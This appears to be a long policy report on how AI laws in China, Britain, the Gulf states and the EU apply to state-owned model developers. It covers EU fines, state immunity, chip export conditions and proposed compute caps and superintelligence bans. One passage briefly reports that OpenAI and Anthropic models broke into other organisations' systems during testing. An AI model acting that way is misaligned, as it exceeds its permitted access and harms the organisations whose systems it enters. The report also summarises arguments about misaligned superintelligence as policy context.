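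### China's exception for work the public does not use

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular uses. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to organisations and individuals that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and prevent illegal content, including political content that the government bans. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

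Article 2 exempts research institutions, universities, companies and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but don't offer it as a service to the mainland public. This exemption, which is important for state laboratories, has no compute limit and doesn't depend on who owns the developer. It is much wider than the EU's research exclusion because it covers work with a commercial or governmental purpose, as long as the public has no access.

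The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit institute founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. If BAAI trained a similar model today and used it only in its own laboratories, China's 2023 rules would impose no duties on it, even if the model took 10^27 FLOP to train and could break into computer networks.

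At the end of August 2023, Chinese authorities cleared the first group of models for public use. The group included InternLM, a family of models from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside products from companies such as Baidu and MiniMax. State institutes evidently needed clearance just as companies did, which is good evidence that China's rules depend on the service rather than its owner.

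The 2023 rules regulate services, so it is less clear how they apply to open weights, which BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both publish for others to download. An institute that uploads weights without running a chatbot can reasonably argue that it provides no service and that the duties fall on whoever builds one. Technical guidance from 2024 partly addressed this problem, saying that companies building public services on someone else's foundation model should use a registered one. That gave laboratories a reason to register models they wanted Chinese companies to use, but it did not affect models for research or foreign users.

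China regulates some research through measures on ethics review that took effect in December 2023. Universities, research institutes and companies must have a committee examine scientific work that carries ethical risks. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including the development of algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer social attitudes. These measures can apply to BAAI before it releases anything. But the first review is internal, and the list of projects for outside review covers political influence more clearly than cyberattacks or biological weapons.

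China's approach makes sense if the main danger of AI is what the public reads, but it is poorly suited to dangers that can arise inside a laboratory, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights.

### Britain and the Crown

Britain has no statute that sets duties specifically for developers of foundation models. In its 2023 white paper, the government rejected a system that would "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies", as Park quotes it, and left existing regulators to deal with particular uses. Developers must still follow data protection law if they train on personal data, and they may infringe copyright if they copy books without permission. Neither law depends on how much compute is used in training or requires tests for dangerous capabilities.

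If Parliament passed a law on model developers, it might not bind the government. British courts presume that a statute doesn't bind the Crown, which here means central government, unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. In 2017 the Supreme Court applied this presumption and held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown in state-run prisons.

An AI statute without a clause binding the Crown would probably leave out ministries, the armed forces and the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. It would still cover Cosine and the universities of Bristol and London, because they are not part of the Crown, even when they depend on public money. The Data Protection Act 2018 expressly binds the Crown and treats each government department as a separate person, so a department can have duties of its own. A future AI law could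 easily cover state developers by copying those provisions.

### Principles in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The governments behind Falcon and ALLaM have published principles for AI but appear to have no binding law on the development of foundation models. The UAE's 2024 AI charter contains 12 principles on matters such as safety, privacy and human oversight, but no compute threshold or penalties. Dubai's financial free zone has binding rules on AI systems that process personal data, but these apply within the zone, and TII is in Abu Dhabi.

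The UAE's federal data protection law is also binding, but it exempts government data and government authorities that process personal data. TII might claim this exemption as an arm of a government council, or it might not qualify because it is a limited liability company. This mixed status makes TII easier to classify as a provider in the EU, but it could help TII avoid the data protection law in the UAE.

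Saudi Arabia's data authority, SDAIA, wrote voluntary AI ethics principles for public and private developers, and it also wrote guidelines on generative AI. The kingdom's data protection law goes further than the UAE's because it covers public bodies as well as companies. However, SDAIA was the law's first supervisor, so it was responsible for overseeing its own use of personal data while it was building ALLaM.

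Governments can control these developers even without legislation. The Saudi crown prince chairs HUMAIN and could stop a training run with a phone call. But the government decides what this control protects, and nobody outside the government can rely on it. If someone used a Saudi model to attack a foreign hospital, the hospital could not point to any duty that HUMAIN had broken under the ethics principles.

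### Four developers under each law

In the table, each developer is assumed to train a state-of-the-art general model with more than 10^26 FLOP, publish the weights and offer a free chatbot to people in the jurisdiction. The ministry and the university are foreign public bodies, like Poland's digital ministry and ETH Zurich. The answers cover duties under AI laws, not whether anyone could enforce them.

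If training the models took only 10^25 FLOP, California's and New York's duties would no longer apply, and South Korea's would be limited to notices and labels. The answers under Chinese law would stay the same, as would those under EU law if the models were just above the EU's threshold.

| Law | TII | HUMAIN | A ministry | A public university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bound | Bound | Probably bound | Probably bound |
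| California, SB 53 | Bound, probably as a large developer | Bound as a large developer | Unclear | Probably bound, and as a large developer if its income counts as revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Unclear | Probably bound | Not bound | Probably not bound |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | Bound | Bound | Probably bound | Probably bound |
| China, 2023 generative AI rules | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
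| Britain | No specific duties | No specific duties | No specific duties | No specific duties |
| UAE | Principles only | Principles only | Principles only | Principles only |
| Saudi Arabia | Principles only | Principles only | Principles only | Principles only |

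## What state developers have disclosed, and how duties can be enforced against them

Poland's digital ministry and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus have described their training data better than most large companies have. TII and HUMAIN appear to have published no such description, though EU law may not require one from them yet. If a state developer breaks the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test the model, order it off the market and impose a fine. Fines work poorly against a body that has no turnover, or no property in the EU.

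### How researchers in Dublin grade the summaries

Most documents the Act requires go to regulators or business customers, but the summary of training content is public, so outsiders can compare developers. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin does this, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its method.

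The researchers split the Commission's template into 242 small questions, such as whether the summary names the provider and whether it gives a contact. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade. The researchers average the scores within eight sections, then across them, and convert the results into letter grades from A+ to F.

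A developer can get a low grade without breaking the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues treat the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more. They skip questions that don't apply, which helps developers with simple data. Apertus scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections, and four of those six had no applicable questions about usefulness.

The scoring also depends on personal judgement. One evaluator scores a summary and another checks the result, which is weaker than two people scoring independently. The published totals don't quite match the described method. A plain average of Apertus's eight transparency scores is 95.2%, but the lab gives 92.9%, probably because sections with more questions count for more. The evaluators judge the summary, so they can't tell whether a developer has left out a dataset that nobody else knows about.

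### What the grades show

By early December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. This is a selection:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| PLLuM 12B base | Polish digital ministry | B+ | C+ |
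| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The Swiss AI Initiative, a joint programme of EPFL, ETH Zurich and their partners, lost most of its points on the first Apertus summary for describing the data as public text from the web without naming categories such as legal text or computer code. It also didn't say which EU languages the data included. The researchers contacted four providers about their results, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time the paper was written. It promised to fix the problems in its next summary. The transparency grade for Apertus 1.5 is nevertheless lower. That version also handles images and audio, which may have made its data harder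 to describe.

PLLuM's summary was graded much higher for transparency than for usefulness. Bielik, a Polish model from the open collaboration SpeakLeash, received the same two grades. Its summary cited outside papers for details it should have included. The lab has not yet graded the summary for the PLLuM version trained to follow instructions.

Most of the developers with the best grades already publish their data or methods, which probably explains their grades better than public ownership does. Pleias, a small private French company, has the highest grades on the list, and Hugging Face, also private, received B+ for both qualities. Large companies have more to lose from a detailed summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that no summary it had found mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits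 over AI training.

### Why TII and HUMAIN are on neither list

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have models on that list. Neither TII nor HUMAIN has a model on the list or a summary among the 80 published. Probably neither has published one, though the lab could have missed it, since it found some companies' summaries only by following several links or by accident.

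This may be legal for TII. In August the lab said it was leaving out models whose summaries are not due until 2027, which probably covers most of the Falcon family. Falcon Perception, from May 2026, is newer but has only 600 million parameters. It would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, so it is almost certainly too small to count as a general-purpose model.

This argument is weaker for HUMAIN, which launched ALLaM 34B in late August 2025, a few weeks too late to qualify for the 2027 deadline. HUMAIN can argue that it offered the model through an Arabic chat application not aimed at people in the EU. That defence would be much harder to make for humain-m3 if HUMAIN puts the weights on an international repository under its own name. HUMAIN would then owe a training-data summary immediately. MiniMax has already published one for the underlying M3 model, but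 it may not cover the trillion tokens of Arabic added later.

### Voluntary commitments

None of the four state developers (TII, HUMAIN, the Polish ministry and the Swiss AI Initiative) has signed the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories at the start of August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

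This is weak evidence about their conduct, because signing is optional and the code offers them little. A developer of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold needs only a copyright policy and a training summary, and the summary has a template separate from the code. However, the European Commission may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. The Swiss institutions would have a stronger reason to sign if a future Apertus model used more than 10^25 FLOP in training.

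TII made a safety commitment and was late in keeping it. In May 2024, it was one of 16 organisations that agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* set the deadline as the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024).

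METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the list still named TII among six signatories without a framework. Twelve companies had published one, including G42, another Abu Dhabi developer with close ties to the ruling family, so the emirate's politics did not prevent publication. The six also included MiniMax, which later built HUMAIN's largest model. HUMAIN did not exist when the others signed.

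TII's best excuse for the delay is that the commitments concern frontier models, and it had stopped making models near the frontier. But METR offers a sample framework for developers that have not reached the frontier, and TII could have adapted it in a few weeks. No regulator can penalise TII for the delay, because the commitments are not law.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties of model providers. In answer to a question about the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says it prefers to start with informal technical talks and use its formal powers as a fallback.

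The AI Office's lightest formal power is to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information". In some, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft and how much access they give outside testers. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office approached developers that had published no training summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't answer gets another request, and then risks a fine.

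The Commission did not name the recipients. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said only that they were located across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). TII or HUMAIN could therefore have received a request, but there is no evidence that either did.

The office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if documents are insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The detailed rules, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. It can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity.

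A company would find this rule intrusive, but a government might not tolerate it at all. If a state laboratory ran its model on a government network, the rule would let foreign officials work inside that network without a record of their actions. The power to demand access matters most for closed state models, but their owners are also the most likely to refuse.

The Commission can also order a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may instead offer its own remedies for a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A government may find this option the most acceptable because it can present the remedies as its own decision.

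When a matter is urgent, the Commission can issue interim orders based on preliminary evidence before it opens a case. One purpose of these orders is to keep a model off the market. If the model has open weights, an order can be fully effective only before the weights are released.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, plus any time the case spends in court.

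The AI Office has few people to do all this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office of this size has to choose its cases, and so far it has looked at the companies with the most powerful models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. This order of priority is sensible, but it means that a state developer with mid-sized models can expect little attention for some time, whether or not it complies.

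### A fine for a body with no turnover

The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million)

The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with a turnover of €500 million or less, including one with no turnover. A ministry has no turnover in any ordinary sense, so €15 million is probably the most the Polish ministry could be fined. That is about twice the funding it had announced for PLLuM by February 2025. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and would surely impose a far smaller one for a poor training summary.

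The maximum fine for a company with a rich owner depends on whose turnover counts. In competition cases, the EU courts often treat a parent company and its subsidiary as one undertaking and base the maximum fine on the whole group's turnover. The AI Act refers to the provider's turnover, which suggests that only HUMAIN's would count. If the Commission persuaded the courts to include HUMAIN's owner, the Public Investment Fund, every €10 billion of the fund's turnover would add €300 million to the maximum fine.

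A member state can't exempt a ministry that provides a model from a Commission fine. Article 99(8) of the Act lets each member state decide how far its own public authorities can be fined, but Article 99 covers penalties under national rules, mostly for breaches involving AI systems. The Commission fines model providers under Article 101, which has no such provision. Legislators clearly considered public bodies, since they wrote a separate article with lower fines for the EU's own institutions, but they made no exception for public bodies that provide models.

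The Commission may struggle to collect the fine. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires national authorities to enforce Commission decisions that impose payments on "persons other than States", but a Polish ministry has no legal personality separate from the Polish state. If the ministry refused to pay, the Commission probably could not send bailiffs and would have to take Poland to the Court of Justice for breaching EU law. The Court can impose penalties on a member state that ignores its judgments. When Poland refused to pay penalties over a coal mine at Turów, the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

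Even if Poland paid a fine, public money would move from Warsaw to the EU budget and no shareholder or executive would lose anything, though the fine might embarrass a minister. Publishing the finding may well give a public body a stronger incentive to comply than the payment would.

### Whether immunity would protect a foreign state company

A Gulf developer might respond to the Commission by invoking state immunity. That argument depends on several claims, most of which are weak for a company that has released a model.

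A state-owned developer that claims immunity must show that it counts as the state. The 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which courts use as a guide even where it does not bind them, protects a state-owned company only when it exercises sovereign authority. British law takes a similar approach, so state ownership alone does not give a company immunity under either. Neither TII nor HUMAIN exercises sovereign authority when it publishes a language model.

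American law, which would matter if California sued, presumes immunity more readily. A company qualifies for the presumption if a foreign state directly owns most of its shares. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that owning a company through another company isn't enough. HUMAIN's status could therefore depend on whether a court regarded the Public Investment Fund as part of the Saudi state or as a separate entity. TII could face the same question about Abu Dhabi's technology council.

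The activity must also be sovereign and not commercial. American courts decide this by looking at what a state did, whatever its reasons. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that issuing bonds was commercial because private parties issue them too, even though Argentina was trying to stabilise its currency. Private companies also release AI models, so a government's wish to protect the Arabic language would not make a release sovereign.

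In 2023, a federal court in California rejected a claim of sovereign immunity by the Public Investment Fund, HUMAIN's owner, and ordered it to hand over documents in a dispute over the LIV Golf league. The court found that the fund's role in founding and running the league was commercial. The fund appealed, but the parties ended the case before a higher court ruled.

The commercial test also means that immunity would seldom protect a foreign ministry covered by the EU's AI Act. The Act applies to a release only if the supply is a commercial activity, so a ministry that shows its free upload is not commercial isn't a provider and doesn't need immunity. If it fails to show this, it has already lost much of its case for immunity. The Act's test is whether the supply takes place in a business context, while the immunity test is whether a private party could do the same thing. The immunity test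 is easier to meet, so a release that is commercial under the Act would usually be commercial for the purposes of immunity too.

Immunity also probably does not stop a regulator from opening a case, since the UN convention is mainly about courts. In 2012, the Commission opened competition proceedings against Gazprom, which is majority-owned by the Russian state. Within days, President Putin signed a decree requiring strategic companies to get the government's permission before giving information to foreign regulators. The Commission continued, and in 2018 it accepted binding commitments from Gazprom without imposing a fine. Immunity did not block the case, but the case took almost six years, and Gazprom had a large European business to protect.

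HUMAIN can resist the seizure of property much more easily than it can resist a lawsuit, because courts are stricter about allowing seizure than about hearing a case. They generally allow seizure only of commercial property, and protect embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves. HUMAIN's separate legal personality weakens its claim to immunity but also protects its owner, so a creditor of HUMAIN can normally seize HUMAIN's own assets but not the Saudi state's.

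A developer that gives its models away may own almost nothing in the EU. The Commission has five years to collect a fine once it becomes final, though each attempt to collect restarts the period. Even repeated attempts may not be enough. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman, won about $2.3 million from Russia in a 1998 arbitration and spent more than a decade trying to recover it from Russian state property in Germany and Sweden.

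Duties are easier to enforce against the Swiss institutions, EPFL and ETH Zurich, because they are legal persons with European partners and EU research grants. EU financial rules let the Commission deduct what a body owes from what it is due to receive, so the Commission might not have to seize assets.

State immunity is a poor defence for TII or HUMAIN against a finding that they broke the law, but it can help protect a state and its assets from having to pay a fine. Orders controlling access to the European market are more useful than fines, because a company that wants European customers has to obey them even if the Commission can't seize its money. Neither would have much effect on a state developer that doesn't want European customers.

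### Regulators that develop models

A regulator that develops models has to judge its own work. It probably knows the subject well, but it has a reason to overlook its own failures, and competitors may not trust it with their trade secrets.

Saudi Arabia moved its model, ALLaM, from the regulator, SDAIA, to HUMAIN. This reduced the conflict of interest, because SDAIA's staff no longer have to assess a product that their colleagues are building, but it didn't remove it. SDAIA answers to the prime minister, who also chairs HUMAIN, so an official who wanted to stop a HUMAIN release would be challenging his superior. A real separation would need a regulator whose head the prime minister could not easily dismiss.

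Poland's digital ministry publishes PLLuM and also drafted the bill for a national AI regulator. The EU limits this conflict of interest by having the AI Office supervise general-purpose models, so neither the ministry nor a Polish regulator it helped create decides whether PLLuM complies. The Dublin researchers provide another check, since their grades don't depend on any government.

The Commission also has a conflict of interest, though a milder one. The department that contains the AI Office also funds European models, including OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models in the EU's languages. If one of these models broke the Act, the department would have to investigate a project it had paid for. The EU has no higher AI regulator to take over the case, though a company that thought the Commission had favoured a project it funds could complain to the European Ombudsman.

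### Platforms and cloud companies

Private companies control much of what a state developer needs. Falcon, PLLuM, Apertus and the smaller ALLaM models reach users through Hugging Face, which could remove any of them in minutes. The AI Office's orders go to the provider of a model, not to the website that hosts it. The EU's Digital Services Act may fill this gap. It requires hosting services to deal with reports of illegal content, which it defines broadly enough to include material offered in breach of EU law. It is unclear whether the Act covers the weights of a model whose only breach is a missing training summary.

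Removing a model from Hugging Face, the main repository, would greatly reduce its audience, since most developers look there first. Determined users could still get the model, because other sites could host copies within hours. Hugging Face would also be judging whether governments had complied with the law, without a regulator's powers or a court's safeguards. It would do better to show clearly whether each model has a training summary, which would put some pressure on developers without treating anyone unfairly.

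Cloud companies have more influence, because they can act before a model exists. Amazon supplied the machines for Falcon-180B and could have stopped the training run at any point. In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such a rule would have covered an institute like TII regardless of who owned it. The government had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later.

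A cloud company has little reason to impose such conditions voluntarily, because a state laboratory is a valuable customer that can take its business elsewhere. Cloud companies also lose this leverage once a government has its own data centre, as the Gulf states increasingly do.

### The conditions on chips for the Gulf

The strongest outside leverage over TII and HUMAIN probably comes from their need for American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, 35,000 of them would reach the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days and the American threshold of 10^26 in about 33 days. HUMAIN, now well below the EU threshold, could therefore reach both with the chips from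 a single licence.

Conditions on chip export licences avoid most of the problems with fines. HUMAIN accepts the conditions to get the chips, so it has little basis to object that they infringe Saudi sovereignty. The United States can enforce them by refusing the next shipment, without seizing any property. This works whether the buyer is a ministry or a company, even if it has no turnover.

The published conditions concern the hardware, mainly whether China could obtain it. The US government has not announced any requirement to test the models that HUMAIN trains on the chips, or to report how much computing went into them. It could add both, for example through a licence that requires the buyer to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP and to let outside experts test the model before its release. These requirements would go further than any AI law that Gulf state developers face at home.

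Such conditions would protect only the interests Washington chose to protect. An author in Warsaw whose books were in the training data would gain nothing from them, and a US administration that wanted to sell more chips could quickly drop them. The threat also weakens after delivery, because chips already in Riyadh keep working for years. More US pressure also makes Chinese hardware more attractive to a company that already buys its largest model from a Chinese developer.

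## Whether limits on AI development should bind states

Some researchers and politicians want to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train AI, or to allow only narrow, tool-like systems. The proposals written as treaties would bind governments. Others address companies, or leave it unclear whether a government department would have to comply. The case for binding states that train the most powerful models is strong, but the known state-trained models are much smaller.

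### A treaty that would have stopped Apertus

Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects it to wipe out humanity if developers build it with anything like today's methods. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades.

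Under the draft, each country agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The ban covers a defence ministry as clearly as a start-up, and the article on training makes no exception for armed forces.

The main cap is 10^24 FLOP. A lower cap of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Any training run above 10^22 needs permission. The country must report its training code and data to the treaty's technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site.

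The table shows how these rules would apply to state-backed training if the treaty had taken effect just before each developer started, assuming that the models the Polish team and Cosine built on already existed.

| Training | FLOP | Would the draft allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, large | 7.7×10^24 | No |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8×10^24 | No |
| Apertus 1.5, small | 9.2×10^23 | Yes, with American and Chinese approval |
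| Cosine's full award on Isambard-AI | 7.1×10^23 | No, if Cosine spends it on training older weights further |
| ALLaM-7B | 2.2×10^23 | Yes, with American and Chinese approval |
| Llama 3.1 on the full Polish collection | 5.9 to 7.6×10^22 | Yes, with American and Chinese approval |

A ministry in Warsaw that wanted to improve Llama's Polish would therefore need permission from Beijing. Governments start sovereign AI programmes largely to avoid needing such permission, so many would find the draft hard to accept.

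Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep increasing what a given amount of computing can achieve. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

The draft binds every member government but doesn't treat them all equally. The United States and China are the first members of its Executive Council. The technical body can permit larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine, but either country can veto its decisions. Switzerland could train a successor to Apertus only if neither country objected.

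The idea predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computing power, and a commitment to avoid an AI arms race. Such a commitment makes sense only if it covers governments, since they would be the ones racing.

Miotti later founded the campaign group ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years through action coordinated among countries rather than imposed by a single power. It begins with national licences for developers and adds a treaty under which governments guarantee to each other that they aren't building superintelligence. The guarantee would cover a government's own laboratories. Each country's law would determine whether a ministry also needed a licence at home.

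### Caps and bans written with companies in mind

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, suggests a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP for training a model, and a limit of 10^20 operations a second for running it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he expanded in 2025, he argues that AI differs from ordinary software because people can't reliably predict or explain what it will do. He would keep AI as a tool. Developers could build systems that are highly intelligent, general or autonomous, but not all three.

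An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* describes how such a cap could start. The US government would ask any company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips manufactured there to stop new training runs that might exceed the cap, and would urge other countries to follow. The request could apply to HUMAIN and TII, companies with American suppliers, but not to a foreign ministry or a US government laboratory. The chip test would also cover few developers if officials read it literally, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors.

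Aguirre's technical measures would bind states more effectively than his request to companies. Chips could carry a mechanism that allows only a certain amount of training before they need a new licence, and it would work on a ministry's machines just as it does on a company's. However, a government that issued licences for its own chips could ignore the limit, while one that relied on another country's licences would give that country the power to shut down its chips.

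The counting rules in *Keep the Future Human* also suit states that build on other developers' work. If a small model is trained on a larger one's output, the training compute of both counts, so a state couldn't stay under the proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP by letting a company do most of the training abroad. The European Commission, by contrast, leaves out the larger model's training. The rule hardly matters for now, because the cap is about 130 times the compute used to train the largest Apertus model.

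The American bill introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence regardless of the computing used. Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover a system able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had written rules.

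The summary doesn't specify whether "person or entity" includes government bodies. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency wasn't a "person" under a patent law, because courts presume that the word excludes the government unless the law shows otherwise. "Entity" sounds broader, but a court might want clearer wording before deciding that Congress had barred the Pentagon from building an AI system.

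The penalties suggest that the sponsors were thinking of companies, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill holds the frontier laboratories to what they have said about the danger. An offending entity would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving it, and nobody can dissolve the Department of Defense this way. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which could deter a secret government project better than any fine if it applied to officials.

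The bill relies on diplomacy to reach other countries. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it would direct the US government to work with them to prevent superintelligence worldwide. If Congress passed the bill without binding federal agencies, American diplomats would have to ask other governments not to build superintelligence while those agencies could still build it.

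OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 doesn't bind governments. The company wants AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. A state laboratory could presumably join, but it wouldn't be required to.

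OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Perplexity is calculated from the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and a lower score is better. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Outsiders can measure perplexity only for models they can run. The score also depends on the test text, so a state model trained mainly on Arabic could look weak on an English test and still be very capable in Arabic.

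The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. If governments created it by treaty, they could also put their own laboratories under it, which an agreement among companies can't do.

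### Whether public ownership makes a model safer

The simplest argument for including states is that a model's danger doesn't depend on who owns it. The same weights can help an attacker break into a hospital's network whether a ministry or a company trained them. Public ownership offers even less protection against the danger that worries MIRI most. Scher and colleagues argue that developers can't reliably give a model the goals they want, because an automated training process sets its weights and nobody can interpret the result well. That argument also applies to a ministry that trains models this way.

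The best reply is that who owns a model affects how carefully people handle it. In a democracy, voters can remove a government, members of parliament can question ministers, and auditors and courts can demand records. A company's managers answer mainly to its shareholders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive had just proposed slowing AI down, was winning the commercial race. People who distrust companies' judgement for this reason may well prefer that of an elected government.

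Elections are a weak check on secret work, however. Polish voters can find out about PLLuM because the ministry publishes it, but they would learn little about a model that an intelligence agency trained for itself. Elections also come too late if the harm is irreversible, and they give no say to foreigners who may suffer it. In Saudi Arabia and the UAE, voters can't remove the rulers who control the developers.

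Elected governments have also been careless with dangerous technology. The Fernald plant in Ohio, which processed uranium for American nuclear weapons, polluted local soil and groundwater. Ohio sued the US Department of Energy, but in 1992 the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't fine the department for past breaches of pollution laws because Congress had never clearly agreed to such fines. Within months, Congress amended the hazardous-waste law to let states fine federal sites. Democratic accountability eventually worked, decades after the plant opened, by making the government obey the same rules as everyone else.

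### Where the work would go

A cap that covered only companies might move the most dangerous work into government. Suppose a law stopped companies from training models above 10^26 FLOP but exempted the state. A company with the staff and chips to train a larger model couldn't train one to sell to banks, but it could offer to train one for the defence ministry. If the ministry accepted, the model would still be built, and fewer outsiders would be able to examine it.

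OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable AI systems, which they see as vital to their security. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities for AI probably didn't exist in 2025, but that governments might build them as they realized how superintelligence would affect international power. No country has tried a cap on AI development, so this shift toward secret state facilities is still a prediction.

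One objection to binding states is that the known state models are far behind the frontier. If no government can train a frontier model, applying the limits to governments would add paperwork and diplomatic trouble without making anyone safer.

But the gap matters less than it seems, because a cap would hold the companies still while an exempt state caught up. Better methods would also help. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If C is the compute needed today, then after t years it is

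C(t) = C ÷ 3^t

At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would, in about two years and four months, take only the 7.7×10^24 FLOP used to train Apertus. This estimate assumes that the state laboratory learns the new methods, which leading companies increasingly keep to themselves.

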